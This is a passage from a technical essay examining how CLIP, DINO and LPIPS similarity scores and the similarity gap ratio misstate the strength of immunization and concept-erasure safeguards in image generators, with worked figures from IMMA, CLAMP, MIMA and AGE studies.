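| Kelly McKernan | 9.34 | 14.99 | 23.34 |
| Kilian Eng | 4.59 | 25.73 | 26.78 |
| Claude Monet | 7.27 | 31.48 | 31.14 |
| Thomas Kinkade | 9.44 | 39.59 | 18.47 |
| Kirbi Fagan | 1.18 | 15.07 | 16.18 |
| Average of the eight | 5.9 | 24.1 | 23.8 |

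The last row averages the rows above. The paper's text gives slightly different averages of 5.5% for CLIP, 23.35% for DINO and 21.84% for one minus LPIPS. It also gives 21.84% as the LPIPS average for a separate experiment on objects, so a copying error may explain part of the mismatch. The differences are too small to affect the conclusions.

All 24 ratios are positive, and Zheng and Yeh found that the gap remained steady throughout the attack. A small user study had similar results. This is good evidence that IMMA changes the outcome of the attack it was designed for. The size of the change is much less clear from the table, because it is about 6% by CLIP and 24% by the other two metrics.

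Which artists IMMA protects best also depends on the metric. Kelly McKernan has the second-highest ratio by CLIP and the lowest by DINO. Thomas Kinkade has the highest ratio by CLIP and DINO, but only the sixth-highest by LPIPS.

### Why the same images give such different ratios

*Model Immunization Cannot Reliably Protect Models from Harmful Adaptation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports the similarities behind these differences for five artists and two methods: IMMA and CLAMP, a more recent method designed to hold up over thousands of fine-tuning steps. The study mainly tested both methods against attackers who depart from the expected procedure, but it first repeated the ordinary attack, in which the attacker trains a low-rank correction on 20 images. The researchers scored the results at five checkpoints against 100 reference images from Stable Diffusion 1.4.

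For IMMA and Van Gogh, the ordinary attack gave these averages:

| | Unprotected | Immunized | Difference | SGR (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-I | 0.8298 | 0.8002 | 0.0296 | 3.58 |
| DINO | 0.4883 | 0.3521 | 0.1362 | 27.88 |
| 1 − LPIPS | 0.6292 | 0.4946 | 0.1346 | 21.42 |
| Mean | | | | 17.63 |

The same pictures produced all three ratios, yet the ratio for DINO is nearly eight times the ratio for CLIP. A factor of 1.7 comes from the denominators, because the SGR divides the CLIP difference by 0.83 and the DINO difference by 0.49. The remaining factor of 4.6 arises because the CLIP score changed much less than the DINO score.

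A small change in the CLIP score can still be a large share of the change that was possible. Ruiz and colleagues found that CLIP-I can stay around 0.6 even when a generator barely learns its subject. If even unrelated images have a high CLIP-I, a safeguard has little room to lower it, and the SGR divides that limited change by a number that consists mostly of similarity the attacker would have had without fine-tuning.

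LPIPS has a different problem, because zero has no special meaning on the scale of one minus LPIPS. For Van Gogh, the LPIPS distance to the reference images rose from 0.3708 to 0.5054 with immunization. The same change is a 36% increase in distance or a 21% decrease in one minus the distance.

Some of the disagreement may also reflect a real effect of immunization. The encoders were trained on different data with different objectives, so immunization could have altered features that DINO represents and CLIP mostly does not. The SGR alone is not enough to separate this effect from that of the scales.

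### Subtracting a floor

The floor of a metric is the similarity that unrelated images already have. If the floor is $f$, an attack on the unprotected model gains only the part of the similarity above $f$, and one can measure how much of that gain the safeguard removes:

$$\text{SGR}_f=\frac{\mathcal M(x_r,x_A)-\mathcal M(x_r,x_I)}{\mathcal M(x_r,x_A)-f}$$

The ordinary SGR is the adjusted ratio with $f=0$. For any floor $f$, the ordinary SGR equals the adjusted ratio multiplied by $1-f/\mathcal M(x_r,x_A)$, so it is much smaller than the adjusted ratio when the floor is high.

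Li and colleagues report no floors, so suppose that unrelated images have a CLIP-I of 0.70 and a DINO score of 0.10. In the Van Gogh test, the adjusted ratio is then 0.0296/0.1298, or about 23%, for CLIP and 0.1362/0.3883, or about 35%, for DINO. The DINO ratio is still higher, but by a factor of about 1.5 instead of nearly eight before the adjustment.

With the same floors, a completely successful safeguard, one that reduced the attacker's Van Goghs to unrelated pictures, would have an SGR of only 16% by CLIP and 80% by DINO. A reader who expects a perfect safeguard to score near 100% would therefore underestimate the protection on both measures.

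In CLAMP's results for Tyler Edlin, CLIP-I falls from 0.9093 to 0.7175, a ratio of 21%, and the DINO score falls from 0.6183 to 0.2472, a ratio of 60%. With the hypothetical floors, these ratios become 92% and 72%, so by CLIP the safeguard would appear to have removed nearly all of the resemblance instead of about a fifth.

The adjusted ratio is sensitive to the floor, however. For IMMA and Van Gogh, a CLIP floor of 0.60 gives a ratio of 13%, while 0.75 gives 37%, which is higher than the DINO figure. Researchers reporting a result therefore have to measure the floor rather than assume it, using the same encoder, cropping and reference images as for the other scores.

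Evaluators also have to decide which unrelated images to use. Photographs of street scenes would probably score lower against a set of paintings than other paintings would. For a safeguard against one artist's style, paintings of similar subjects by other artists seem fairer, because a model that still generates good paintings, but in someone else's style, has not produced the target concept. Another option is to score images from the erased model before the attack. The adjusted ratio is then the share of the attacker's progress that immunization prevented.

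The problem does not arise when Li and colleagues apply the formula to image classifiers, with accuracy in place of similarity. A classifier that guesses at random among 196 types of car is right about 0.5% of the time. If a safeguard lowers an attacker's accuracy from 28% to 14%, the SGR is 50%, and the attacker has lost about half of what the attack would otherwise have achieved.

### Disagreement over which defence is stronger

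A floor changes the size of a ratio, but it cannot change which of two safeguards has the higher ratio by a given metric on a given artist. Both safeguards share the same unprotected model, so the one whose images are less similar to the references always comes out ahead. One might hope, then, that the metrics at least agree on the ranking. For two of the five artists in the study by Li and colleagues, they do not:

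| SGR (%) | CLIP-I | DINO | 1 − LPIPS | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van Gogh, IMMA | 3.58 | 27.88 | 21.42 | 17.63 |
| Van Gogh, CLAMP | 4.20 | 23.27 | 27.77 | 18.41 |
| Kilian Eng, IMMA | 8.32 | 37.35 | 19.72 | 21.80 |
| Kilian Eng, CLAMP | 6.22 | 40.65 | 17.54 | 21.47 |

For Van Gogh, CLAMP is stronger than IMMA by CLIP and LPIPS but weaker by DINO. All three comparisons reverse for Kilian Eng, so a general bias in DINO toward IMMA would not explain the results.

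Chance may account for some of this. Li and colleagues repeated the experiments with different random seeds and report the standard deviation of the mean ratio. For Van Gogh, it is 2.55 points with IMMA and 1.09 with CLAMP, while the two means differ by only 0.78. For Kilian Eng, the standard deviations are 5.62 and 3.24, and the means differ by only 0.33. Li and colleagues do not report the spread for each metric separately, so it is unclear whether the reversals would persist over more runs.

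For the other three artists, CLAMP scores higher than IMMA on all three metrics, usually by a wide margin. For Tyler Edlin, its ratios are roughly two to three times IMMA's. The metrics thus disagree when the two methods' scores are close. This is still a serious limitation, because a new method often improves only slightly on the previous one.

The metrics also give conflicting results in the paper on immunizing several concepts at once, where Zheng and Yeh compared their new method, MIMA, with two simpler extensions of IMMA on ten groups of two or three artists. MIMA beats the stronger extension, Compose, by every metric in seven groups, but the results for the other three depend on the metric. For one pair of artists, Compose has the higher ratio by CLIP (7.38% to 3.89%), while MIMA leads by DINO (42.4% to 31.1%) and LPIPS. For one group of three, Compose leads by DINO, and MIMA leads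 by CLIP and LPIPS.

The choice of metric can even change whether a safeguard appears to help. For another pair of artists, Compose has a ratio of 1.15% by CLIP and 3.02% by LPIPS, but −5.30% by DINO. The first two ratios suggest weak protection, but the DINO ratio suggests that the attacker did better against the immunized model.

Repeating an experiment can also change the results more than switching to a rival method does. IMMA's DINO ratio for Kelly McKernan rose from 14.99% in the original paper to 40.78% in the study by Li and colleagues, while its LPIPS ratio fell from 23.34% to 17.39%. The later study trained the attacker for longer and averaged over several checkpoints, so the figures need not match. Ratios from different papers are therefore no safer to compare than raw scores.

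### What an average conceals

Li and colleagues average the three ratios and report these means as their main results, but the metrics influence the mean unequally. IMMA's ratios for Van Gogh add up to 52.88 points, of which DINO contributes 53%, LPIPS 40% and CLIP 7%. If the CLIP ratio had been zero, the mean would have fallen only from 17.63% to 16.43%. Since a metric's scale partly determines the size of its ratio, DINO can dominate the mean without being the best measure of style.

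MIMA's headline result has the same structure. Zheng and Yeh report that it improves on Compose by an average of 10.94 percentage points across all groups and metrics. The average improvement is about 4 points by CLIP, 13 by DINO and 16 by LPIPS. All three support the claim that MIMA is better on average, but 10.94 is not a good estimate of the improvement on any one metric, and dropping CLIP or LPIPS would change it considerably.

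Adjusting for floors also changes the weight of each metric in a combined score, which can reverse a ranking. For Kilian Eng, the mean of only the CLIP and DINO ratios puts CLAMP ahead of IMMA by 23.4% to 22.8% without floors. With the hypothetical floors of 0.70 for CLIP and 0.10 for DINO, the same images and scores put IMMA ahead by 41.2% to 38.5%.

The order of averaging and dividing makes a further difference. Suppose that a safeguard lowers the similarity for one concept from 0.60 to 0.30 and leaves another at 0.20. The individual ratios are 50% and 0%, and their mean is 25%. If one first averages the similarities, they fall from 0.40 to 0.25, and the ratio is 37.5%. With $A_k$ as the similarity of the unprotected model on concept $k$ and $I_k$ as that of the protected one, the second calculation is

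$$\frac{\sum_k (A_k-I_k)}{\sum_k A_k}=\frac{\sum_k A_k\,\text{SGR}_k}{\sum_k A_k}$$

A ratio of means is thus a weighted mean of the ratios, giving more weight to concepts with a high similarity without the safeguard, while a mean of ratios weights every concept equally. Both are valid, but the mean of ratios can mislead when the attack barely worked even on the unprotected model. If the DINO score is 0.05 without the safeguard and 0.02 with it, the SGR is 60%, although the attack failed in both cases.

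Li and colleagues compute a ratio at each checkpoint, average the ratios over the checkpoints, and then average over the metrics, so readers cannot always reproduce the reported ratios from the printed similarities. For Kelly McKernan with IMMA, the printed DINO scores give 40.4%, whereas the reported SGR is 40.8%. The gap is small because the scores vary little between checkpoints. They vary far more between metrics, so averaging the three Van Gogh similarities before dividing would make a larger difference, giving 15.4% instead of 17.63%.

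Averaging over checkpoints may also hide the fact that a safeguard wears off. Ratios of 40%, 30%, 20%, 10% and 0% have the same mean as five ratios of 20%, but in the first case an attacker who keeps training until the last checkpoint faces no remaining protection. MIMA's results for artistic style avoid this problem because they all come from the 400th training step. That step may not be representative, however, so the accompanying plots of similarity over time are useful.

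### A ratio for other concepts

Zheng and Yeh proposed a second measure, the relative similarity gap ratio (RSGR), to check whether immunization leaves harmless adaptation intact. It compares the images from the immunized model directly with those from the ordinary model, without any reference images:

$$\text{RSGR}=\frac{\mathcal M(x^o_A,x^o_I)-\mathcal M(x_A,x_I)}{\mathcal M(x^o_A,x^o_I)}$$

The first term is the similarity between the two models' images after both have learned some other concept $o$, and the second is the similarity after both have learned the target concept. Ideally the first is high, because immunization should not affect the other concept, and the second is low. A higher RSGR is therefore better.

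Zheng and Yeh computed the ratio for ten personal objects and places, such as a chair, a purse and a castle, each with four to six real photographs. They immunized the model against one of them at a time and adapted it to the target and to the other nine. The average RSGR was positive for all three attack methods:

| RSGR (%) | CLIP-I | DINO |
|---|---|---|
| Textual Inversion | 13.82 | 47.18 |
| DreamBooth | 9.20 | 28.34 |
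| DreamBooth with low-rank adaptation | 11.71 | 34.89 |

The RSGR is relative, so these figures do not show how much immunization harms the other concepts. Suppose a developer immunizes a generator against the toymaker's fox. The RSGR is 33% if the similarity between the two models' images is 0.60 for other toys and 0.40 for the fox, and it is also 33% if the similarities are 0.90 and 0.60. But immunization changed the harmless toys in the first case as much as it changed the fox in the second.

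A similarity of 0.60 may be hard to interpret because two sets of images from the same ordinary model would also differ. Each generation starts from different noise, and training is partly random. Adapting the ordinary model twice and comparing the results would show how much difference to expect without immunization. The RSGR also does not measure whether either model learned the other toy properly, since two models can fail in similar ways.

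A more direct check is to compute the ordinary SGR for the harmless toy, using photographs of that toy as references. The desired value would be near zero.

Zheng and Yeh extended both measures to cover several target concepts at once, but they averaged in a different order for each. The extended SGR is the mean of the target concepts' ratios. The extended RSGR averages the similarities over the targets and over the other concepts, then takes the ratio. The paper reports both percentages together, although only the extended SGR weights all concepts equally.

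### CLIP-T as a test of erasure

Papers on concept erasure often measure success by prompting the edited model for the erased concept and computing CLIP-T, without using reference images or an attack. A low score counts as successful erasure, and a high score on prompts for other concepts counts as successful preservation.

Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, chose this test for artistic style because they know of no reliable style detector and consider human evaluation expensive, slow and easily biased. They erased the style of one of five artists at a time and generated 200 images per artist, using long, artist-specific prompts to make CLIP-T more informative.

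Bui and colleagues introduced Adaptive Guided Erasure (AGE), which trains the model to replace the unwanted concept with a closely related one instead of a fixed neutral one. They compared it with methods including Adversarial Preservation (AP), which the same group developed earlier. They also measured the LPIPS distance between the edited model's images and the original model's. That distance should be large for the erased artist and small for the others. In the table, CLIP-T is the cosine multiplied by 100.

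| | AP | AGE | Better result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP-T, erased artist | 21.57 | 22.44 | Lower |
| LPIPS, erased artist | 0.78 | 0.80 | Higher |
| CLIP-T, other artists | 30.13 | 30.45 | Higher |
| LPIPS, other artists | 0.47 | 0.44 | Lower |

AGE does better than AP on preservation by both metrics. On erasure, AP does better by CLIP-T and AGE by LPIPS. Bui and colleagues describe the CLIP-T results as a trade-off between the two methods and the LPIPS results as a clear win for AGE. They also state that LPIPS may be less suitable than CLIP for verifying whether a concept is present, and should only complement it. By that reasoning, the CLIP-T result deserves more weight, and the evidence that AGE erases styles as well as AP does is weaker than the LPIPS figures suggest. Both differences are small. The methods differ by 0.87 on CLIP-T, about a tenth of the gap between erased and preserved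 artists.

Neither CLIP-T nor LPIPS isolates style. A long prompt might ask for a stone cottage with glowing windows in the style of Thomas Kinkade, and CLIP-T measures how well the image matches the whole prompt. A model that produces a good cottage in a different style would therefore keep a fairly high score, while one that returns noise would probably score lower and appear to have erased the style more thoroughly. The LPIPS distance would rise even if the model kept the style and only rearranged the cottage. The distance was 0.44 even for artists whose styles AGE was supposed to preserve.

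CLIP-T also has a floor, since an image can partly match a prompt without showing the artist's style. One could estimate this floor by having the original model generate the same subjects in no particular style, then scoring those images against the prompts that name the artist's style. An erased model that scored at this level would have lost the style and kept the subject, and a lower score would suggest damage.

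Fuchi and Takagi (2025), in *Erasing with Precision*, complain that papers on erasure use such varied metrics that one can hardly compare their methods. Their alternative, EraseEval, combines four scores. One of them measures whether the edited model still follows prompts for unrelated concepts:

$$M_3=\min\left(1-\frac{\text{CS}_0-\text{CS}_C}{\text{CS}_0},\;1\right)$$

Here $\text{CS}_0$ is the original model's CLIP-T and $\text{CS}_C$ is its CLIP-T after concept $C$ has been erased. The fraction has the same form as the SGR and the same weakness. In the object tests by Bui and colleagues, the Unified Concept Editing method lowered CLIP-T on ordinary captions from 26.4 to 21.4, which corresponds to an $M_3$ of 0.81. A classifier's top five guesses included the preserved object in 97.6% of the original model's images but only 49.5% of the edited model's. The two measurements used different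 prompts, so the comparison is rough, but 0.81 seems too high for a model with that much damage.

Fuchi and Takagi combine their four scores with a geometric mean, the fourth root of their product, so that one low score reduces the result sharply. Scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1 have an ordinary mean of 0.70 but a geometric mean of 0.52. A geometric mean would not work for the SGR, which can be negative, and it would also lower a safeguard's result because of the narrow range of CLIP-I.

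EraseEval uses image similarity in the opposite direction from the SGR. In one of its tests, a language model writes prompts that evoke the erased concept without naming it, such as a swirling starry night for Van Gogh. Fuchi and Takagi then compare the images from the original and edited models and count high similarity as good, because ideally only the erased style should be missing. They check for the concept with other vision models, which describe the edited model's image and answer questions about it. If these models detect the concept, the test score is zero, however similar the images are.

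## Differences between images that the scores miss

The similarity gap ratio works only if the score changes when the target concept disappears. If the encoder gives nearly the same embeddings to the toymaker's fox and a straight-eared fox without a badge, the ratio stays close to zero even when the safeguard has worked. Subtracting a floor doesn't help, because the numerator is still close to zero. This insensitivity usually leads to a false breach, since the images still score high after losing the features that made them the target. It can also contribute to false protection when the decisive feature survives but adds little to the score, because an unrelated change elsewhere in the picture can outweigh it.

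### CLIP-blind pairs

Tong, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Eyes Wide Shut?*, found an automatic way to collect visible differences that CLIP embeddings barely reflect. They were studying chatbots that answer questions about images, and many of these chatbots use CLIP as their image encoder. They searched ImageNet and LAION-Aesthetics, a collection of web images, for what they call CLIP-blind pairs, which have a cosine similarity above 0.95 in CLIP ViT-L/14 but below 0.6 in DINOv2 ViT-L/14. They reasoned that if two clearly different images have nearly the same CLIP embedding, CLIP must have encoded at least one of them ambiguously.

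A CLIP similarity of 0.95 is very high for a safeguard test. In the DreamBooth paper, real photographs of the same subject averaged only 0.885, though that paper may have used a different CLIP encoder. A generated image could therefore lack an obvious feature of the reference photograph and still score higher than another real photograph of the same object.

Tong and colleagues turned 150 of the pairs into a benchmark called MMVP (Multimodal Visual Patterns). A model answers a simple question about each image, such as whether a dog faces left or right, and gets credit for a pair only if both answers are correct. People answered 95.7% of the 300 questions correctly, so the differences are easy to see. All the late-2023 chatbots tested except GPT-4V and Gemini scored below the 25% expected from guessing.

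The chatbots' errors are weaker evidence about CLIP than they seem, because the language model can also cause them. In *VisualScratchpad*, Lim, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined an MMVP picture of a cup held in a gloved hand. The chatbot answered that the cup was on a surface, although features corresponding to gloves were active in its CLIP encoder. It answered correctly when they asked about "a hand with a mitten" instead. This is a single case, and the features came from the tokens for individual patches. CLIP-I uses only the embedding of the whole image, which may lack information that the patch tokens contain.

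A second benchmark, MMVP-VLM, tests CLIP without a language model. Tong and colleagues had GPT-4 sort the differences into nine visual patterns and prepared 15 pairs of images for each, with a caption for every image. A pair counts as correct only if the model matches both images with the right captions. The table gives the share of pairs matched correctly by the original CLIP and by DFN, a later CLIP model with more than twice as many parameters. The examples show what each pattern might mean for the plush fox.

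| Pattern | Example | CLIP ViT-L/14 (%) | DFN ViT-H/14 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation and direction | Faces left or right | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| Presence of specific features | With or without the badge | 13.3 | 26.7 |
| State and condition | New or worn | 20.0 | 73.3 |
| Quantity and count | Two buttons or three | 20.0 | 26.7 |
| Position and relation | On the sofa or beside it | 13.3 | 26.7 |
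| Colour and appearance | Orange or brown | 53.3 | 66.7 |
| Structure and physical characteristics | Crooked or straight ear | 20.0 | 46.7 |
| Text | Wording of the label | 6.7 | 13.3 |
| Viewpoint and perspective | From the front or above | 13.3 | 53.3 |
| Average | | 19.3 | 39.3 |

Tossing a coin for each image would get 25% of the pairs right, so the original CLIP did worse than chance. The scoring rule probably explains this. When two images have nearly the same embedding, CLIP tends to pick the same caption for both, and that always counts as a failure.

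Tong and colleagues conclude that larger models and more training data help only with colour and with state and condition. That may be slightly too strong, since DFN also matched eight of the 15 viewpoint pairs, while the original CLIP matched two. However, their search selected images that the original CLIP ViT-L/14 could not separate, which gives any other encoder an advantage. With only 15 pairs per pattern, each pair also changes the score by 6.7 points.

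Some of this insensitivity is harmless when testing a safeguard. The fox is the same product from the front and from above, so it is useful for an encoder to represent both views alike. But the toymaker might reject an image for a missing badge, an extra button or a misspelt label. CLIP is weak at detecting all three, so using it is likely to produce a false breach.

CLIP does better on colour, but it can detect a colour without connecting it to the right object. In an example from *Unveiling Glitches* (2024), CLIP matched a picture of a man in orange boots more closely with a caption about a girl in an orange shirt than with the correct caption. A toy with the right colours on the wrong parts might still score highly.

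### What newer encoders improve

Researchers have since tried to make CLIP's embeddings more detailed. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *un²CLIP*, start from an image generator that takes a CLIP image embedding as its input instead of a text. They freeze this generator, $G$, and train the CLIP image encoder, $E$, to minimise

$$\min_{E}\;\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon-\epsilon_G(x_t,t,E(x))\rVert^2$$

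This is the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model with the embedding $E(x)$ in place of the caption, but training updates only the encoder. The generator can predict the noise better if the embedding contains more detail about the picture, so the loss rewards the encoder for including detail that a caption would leave out.

Retraining the original CLIP ViT-L/14 with un²CLIP raised its average on MMVP-VLM from 19.3% to 32.6%. Two other methods that use generators to improve CLIP, DIVA and GenHancer, reached 25.9% and 31.9%. None of the three improved on orientation, and un²CLIP fell from two correct pairs out of 15 to none. However, the un²CLIP paper also shows one picture whose orientation the generator reproduced correctly from the retrained embedding but not from the original one. Perhaps the image embedding now records orientation, but the unchanged text encoder does not map "facing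 left" to a matching direction in the embedding space. In that case the benchmark would understate the gain for CLIP-I, which does not use text. One picture cannot settle this, and the paper does not test whether the new encoder is better at comparing a generated object with its reference photographs.

Work from 2026 suggests that CLIP and similar models still have trouble telling some images apart. *Geometry-Aware CLIP Retrieval via Local Cross-Modal Alignment and Steering* (2026) tested CLIP on simple synthetic shapes of the same colour. The model mostly confused pentagons with hexagons, and often stars with triangles. *Reevaluating the Intra-Modal Misalignment Hypothesis in CLIP* (2026) examined SigLIP and SigLIP 2, two later models of the same type. SigLIP 2, unlike CLIP, is also trained by comparing images with each other. In both models, many pairs of images from the same class were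 less similar than some pairs from different classes. For example, two cat images might score as less similar than a cat image and a dog image.

The SigLIP paper makes a good case that this overlap is expected, and even desirable, in a general-purpose encoder. Such an encoder has to represent everything in a picture, and the cosine combines all of it into one number. A more detailed embedding makes it possible to tell two toys apart, but the cosine may still give little weight to their differences.

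### What DINOv2 cannot reveal about CLIP

The search for CLIP-blind pairs counts two images as different only if their DINOv2 similarity is low. It therefore cannot find differences that DINOv2 misses, whether or not CLIP detects them. It also selects extreme cases, so it doesn't measure how often CLIP-I fails on ordinary images.

Later researchers have kept the method and its limitation. *Visual Hallucinations of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2024) repeated the search on another collection of photographs, with a CLIP similarity of at least 0.9 and a DINOv2 similarity of at most 0.55. Yang, Yu and Wei (2026), in *Learning to Group and Order*, look for difficult training examples by taking pairs with similar CLIP embeddings and ranking them by

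$$\text{sim}_{\text{CLIP}}(x,x')-\lambda\,\text{sim}_{\text{DINO}}(x,x')$$

where $\lambda$ sets the weight of the DINO similarity. *Difficult Task Yes but Simple Task No* (2024) avoids the dependence on a second encoder. It takes pairs with a CLIP similarity between 0.96 and 0.99 and relies on people to pick out those that look clearly different. This takes more work, but it can reveal differences that DINOv2 misses too.

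Reporting CLIP-I and the DINO score together helps when one encoder detects a difference that the other misses. Colour may be an example, because CLIP did comparatively well on it, while DINO's training discourages sensitivity to colour shifts. However, agreement between the two scores is limited evidence that images are alike. *Nearly Blank Images, High Semantic Similarity* (2026) shows that images with almost no recognisable content can come close to a chosen target in both OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, and DINOv3. The usual DINO score also relies on the small 2021 transformer, so it may miss differences that the much larger DINOv2 model detects.

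### This dog or another of the same breed

For a private object, the important differences are between members of one class. Ruiz and colleagues argued that CLIP would be poor at detecting these differences and DINO would be better. *EZIGen* (Duan, Ding and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the point with images from its own method, which generates a subject in new scenes from a single photograph without fine-tuning.

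The first illustration compares versions of an image that differ only in the subject's surface texture. The subject's size and pose, the layout and the background are the same. The DINO score varied considerably between the versions, while CLIP-I varied only slightly.

In their second illustration, which uses objects such as a red backpack, Duan and colleagues compared EZIGen's image with one that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had produced from a detailed description of the subject, without the photograph. Stable Diffusion's image did not preserve the subject's details, but it had a higher CLIP-I score than EZIGen's faithful image, which had the higher DINO score. They explain that CLIP-I responds to the overall content, so a generic object of the right kind and colour can score too high, especially if it fills much of the frame.

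This reversal can produce either kind of error. Suppose an attacker gets the exact backpack from an unprotected model but only a generic red one from a protected model. CLIP-I may be higher with the safeguard than without it, which gives a negative similarity gap ratio and a false breach. Now suppose a researcher compares two safeguards, and the attacker gets the exact backpack despite the first but only a generic one with the second. CLIP-I could rank the first safeguard as stronger, which is false protection.

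The illustrations are a few chosen examples, and Duan and colleagues had a stake in the outcome because they reported DINO but not CLIP-I in their main comparison. The illustrations are consistent with the example in the DreamBooth paper, where CLIP-I also ranked a less faithful image higher.

DINO has its own problem with generic objects, which Duan and colleagues' results help to quantify. When they ran their base generator on the DreamBooth test set with text alone, so that no information about the particular subject could reach the images, the DINO score was still 0.362. They list DreamBooth itself at 0.672. A safeguard that reduced DreamBooth's output to generic dogs and backpacks would therefore have a similarity gap ratio of about

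$$\frac{0.672-0.362}{0.672}=46\%$$

although it had removed everything specific to the subject. The exact figure depends on the generator and the prompts, but more than half of the score can come from an object of roughly the right kind. For a safeguard on a particular object, generic members of the same class thus provide a more suitable floor than unrelated photographs do.

The scores can also miss small details. A badge that covers 2% of the picture occupies about four of the 196 patches in the usual DINO encoder and about one of the 49 in CLIP ViT-B/32. Neither training objective accounts for how much the badge matters to the toymaker. A texture that covers the whole subject, as in Duan and colleagues' first illustration, is easier to detect.

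### Artistic style

Style is harder to define than an object. In *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024) define it as the global characteristics of an image that people identify with an artist or movement, including colour, brushstrokes, composition and perspective. They point out that self-supervised training such as DINO's usually works against these characteristics, because the colour shifts and blurring that help an encoder recognise a horse also train it to ignore palette and brushwork.

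CLIP's training includes no such changes, and its captions often name well-known painters. However, scoring with either encoder starts by shrinking the image. Reducing a painting from 1,024 to 224 pixels on each side merges about 21 pixels into one, so fine brushwork may be lost before the encoder receives the image.

Somepalli and colleagues measured how much information about artists the embeddings still contain. Using WikiArt, a collection of 80,096 artworks by 1,119 artists, they checked how often the artwork with the embedding most similar to a given artwork's was by the same artist. They also tested their own encoder, Contrastive Style Descriptors (CSD).

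| Encoder | Closest artwork by the same artist (%) |
|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.09 |
| DINO ViT-B/16 | 44.0 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 52.2 |
| CSD ViT-B | 56.2 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 59.4 |
| CSD ViT-L | 64.6 |

CLIP and DINO both capture some of the style in the WikiArt paintings, although part of their success may come from painters who return to the same subjects. CLIP does better than DINO, so the DreamBooth paper's reasons for preferring DINO for objects do not carry over to style. In the tests of IMMA, DINO gave much larger similarity gap ratios for style than CLIP-I did, but the WikiArt results give no reason to think that DINO measured style better.

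Somepalli and colleagues made CSD by training CLIP further on 511,921 images with 3,840 style tags, which they extracted from captions. One part of the loss moves the embeddings of images that share a tag, such as an artist's name, closer together and moves the others apart. Another part moves the embeddings of two versions of the same image closer together. They made these versions only by flipping, rotating and resizing, which leave the style intact, and not by blurring or changing colours.

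They then used CSD to test whether a generator can imitate a given artist, which is close to what a safeguard test asks. For each of 96 artists, they averaged the embeddings of the artist's paintings into a prototype and compared it with images that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had generated in the artist's style. Greg Rutkowski's similarity was low, and they later learned of a report that his work was missing from the model's training data. They suggested that a similarity below 0.5 indicates the style is absent and a similarity above 0.8 indicates it is present.

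Fixed thresholds would be convenient for testing safeguards, since a researcher could reach a verdict without attacking an unprotected model for comparison. Frochte (2026), in *When Style Similarity Scores Fail*, examined whether CSD scores support such a reading. For each of 91 artists, represented by 1,799 artworks in all, he computed a discrimination gap

$$g_k=w_k-\max_{j\neq k} m_{kj}$$

where $w_k$ is the median cosine between two works by artist $k$, and $m_{kj}$ is the median cosine between a work by $k$ and one by artist $j$. If the gap is negative, the artist's works are typically closer to somebody else's than to one another.

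The gap was negative for 23 of the 91 artists. Pairs of works by Raphael had a median similarity of 0.335, while pairs of a Raphael and a Mantegna had 0.420. For the Russian landscape painter Isaac Levitan, the median was 0.289 among his own works and 0.319 between his works and Ivan Shishkin's. The closest rival was usually an artist of the same tradition. Many of the gaps are small, and the 95% confidence interval was entirely below zero only for Delacroix and Kawanabe Kyōsai. The overall pattern is more certain, because the number of negative gaps stayed between 16 and 28 when Frochte resampled the artworks. Averaging over all of an artist's works, as is normal in style tests, reduced the number from 23 to 15.

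Frochte found that CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2 all confuse artists within the same tradition. A search for CLIP-blind pairs would overlook this weakness because DINOv2 shares it. If a safeguard turned an attacker's imitation Levitans into imitation Shishkins, the score might not fall. The test would then record a false breach, although an expert would see that the style had changed.

A fixed threshold can also miss real similarity. A researcher who applied the 0.5 limit to single pairs of images would conclude that most pairs of genuine Raphaels did not share a style. By the same rule, a good imitation of Raphael would count as a success for the safeguard, even though the safeguard had failed to prevent the imitation. Somepalli and colleagues proposed the limit for comparisons with an artist's prototype, so applying it to single pairs goes beyond what they claimed.

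Frochte recommends cross-domain similarity local scaling (CSLS), a correction that lowers the similarity of two images if either is close to many others. Goya's works form such a dense cluster in CSD that they are the nearest rivals of several quite different artists. The correction reduced the number of negative gaps from 15 to four without retraining. It requires works by other artists, so someone testing a safeguard for a little-known illustrator would have to gather drawings by the artists whose style is closest to hers. Those drawings could also be used to measure the floor.

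Other researchers avoid a specially trained style encoder. *DiffSim* (2024) measures similarity using the internal features of a diffusion model, without fine-tuning it. To test *StyleGuard*, their method of protective perturbation, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) train one model on an artist's original images and another on the protected versions. They give both models the same prompt, such as a painting of a house, to try to exclude differences of subject, and compare 100 pictures from each. Their main measure is the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of two sets of embeddings. Damage to the pictures also raises the FID, so the value can be high even if the style is still recognisable in the spoiled images, and the protection could be false.

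### Faces

People notice even slight distortions in faces, as Duan and colleagues observe, but training CLIP and DINO requires little of this precision. CLIP learns to match images with captions, and the same caption can fit two brown-haired strangers, although CLIP may do better with celebrities because captions often name them. DINO learns to match crops of the same image, and it can match crops of a portrait by the hair, the clothing or a patterned wall as well as by the face.

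CLIP and DINO similarity can make a safeguard look weaker or stronger than it is. If a protected model produces a stranger with the right hair and jacket, the similarity may stay high, and the researcher may wrongly conclude that the safeguard failed. If it produces the right person with different hair and clothes, the face may occupy too few patches to keep the similarity high, and the researcher may report that the safeguard worked when it did not.

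Face-recognition networks are designed to tell whether two pictures show the same person. Their developers train them on many labelled photographs of each person, so that pictures of one person receive similar embeddings despite changes in light and expression, and pictures of different people do not. A program crops the image around the face, which removes most of the clothing and background, and computes the cosine similarity from the crop. For their tests on faces, Li, Zhang and colleagues used an identity match score from Anti-DreamBooth, an earlier method of protective perturbation. They took 100 people from CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, and used ten pictures of each for the attack and ten others for the evaluation.

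Duan and colleagues' results for generated people give some support to identity scores. The researchers used a score from FastComposer, an earlier method for generating people, and also asked evaluators which method's image best preserved the person's identity.

| Method | Identity score | Share of evaluators' choices |
|---|---|---|
| DreamBooth | 0.273 | 0.13 |
| PhotoMaker | 0.495 | 0.21 |
| FastComposer | 0.514 | 0.27 |
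| EZIGen | 0.598 | 0.39 |

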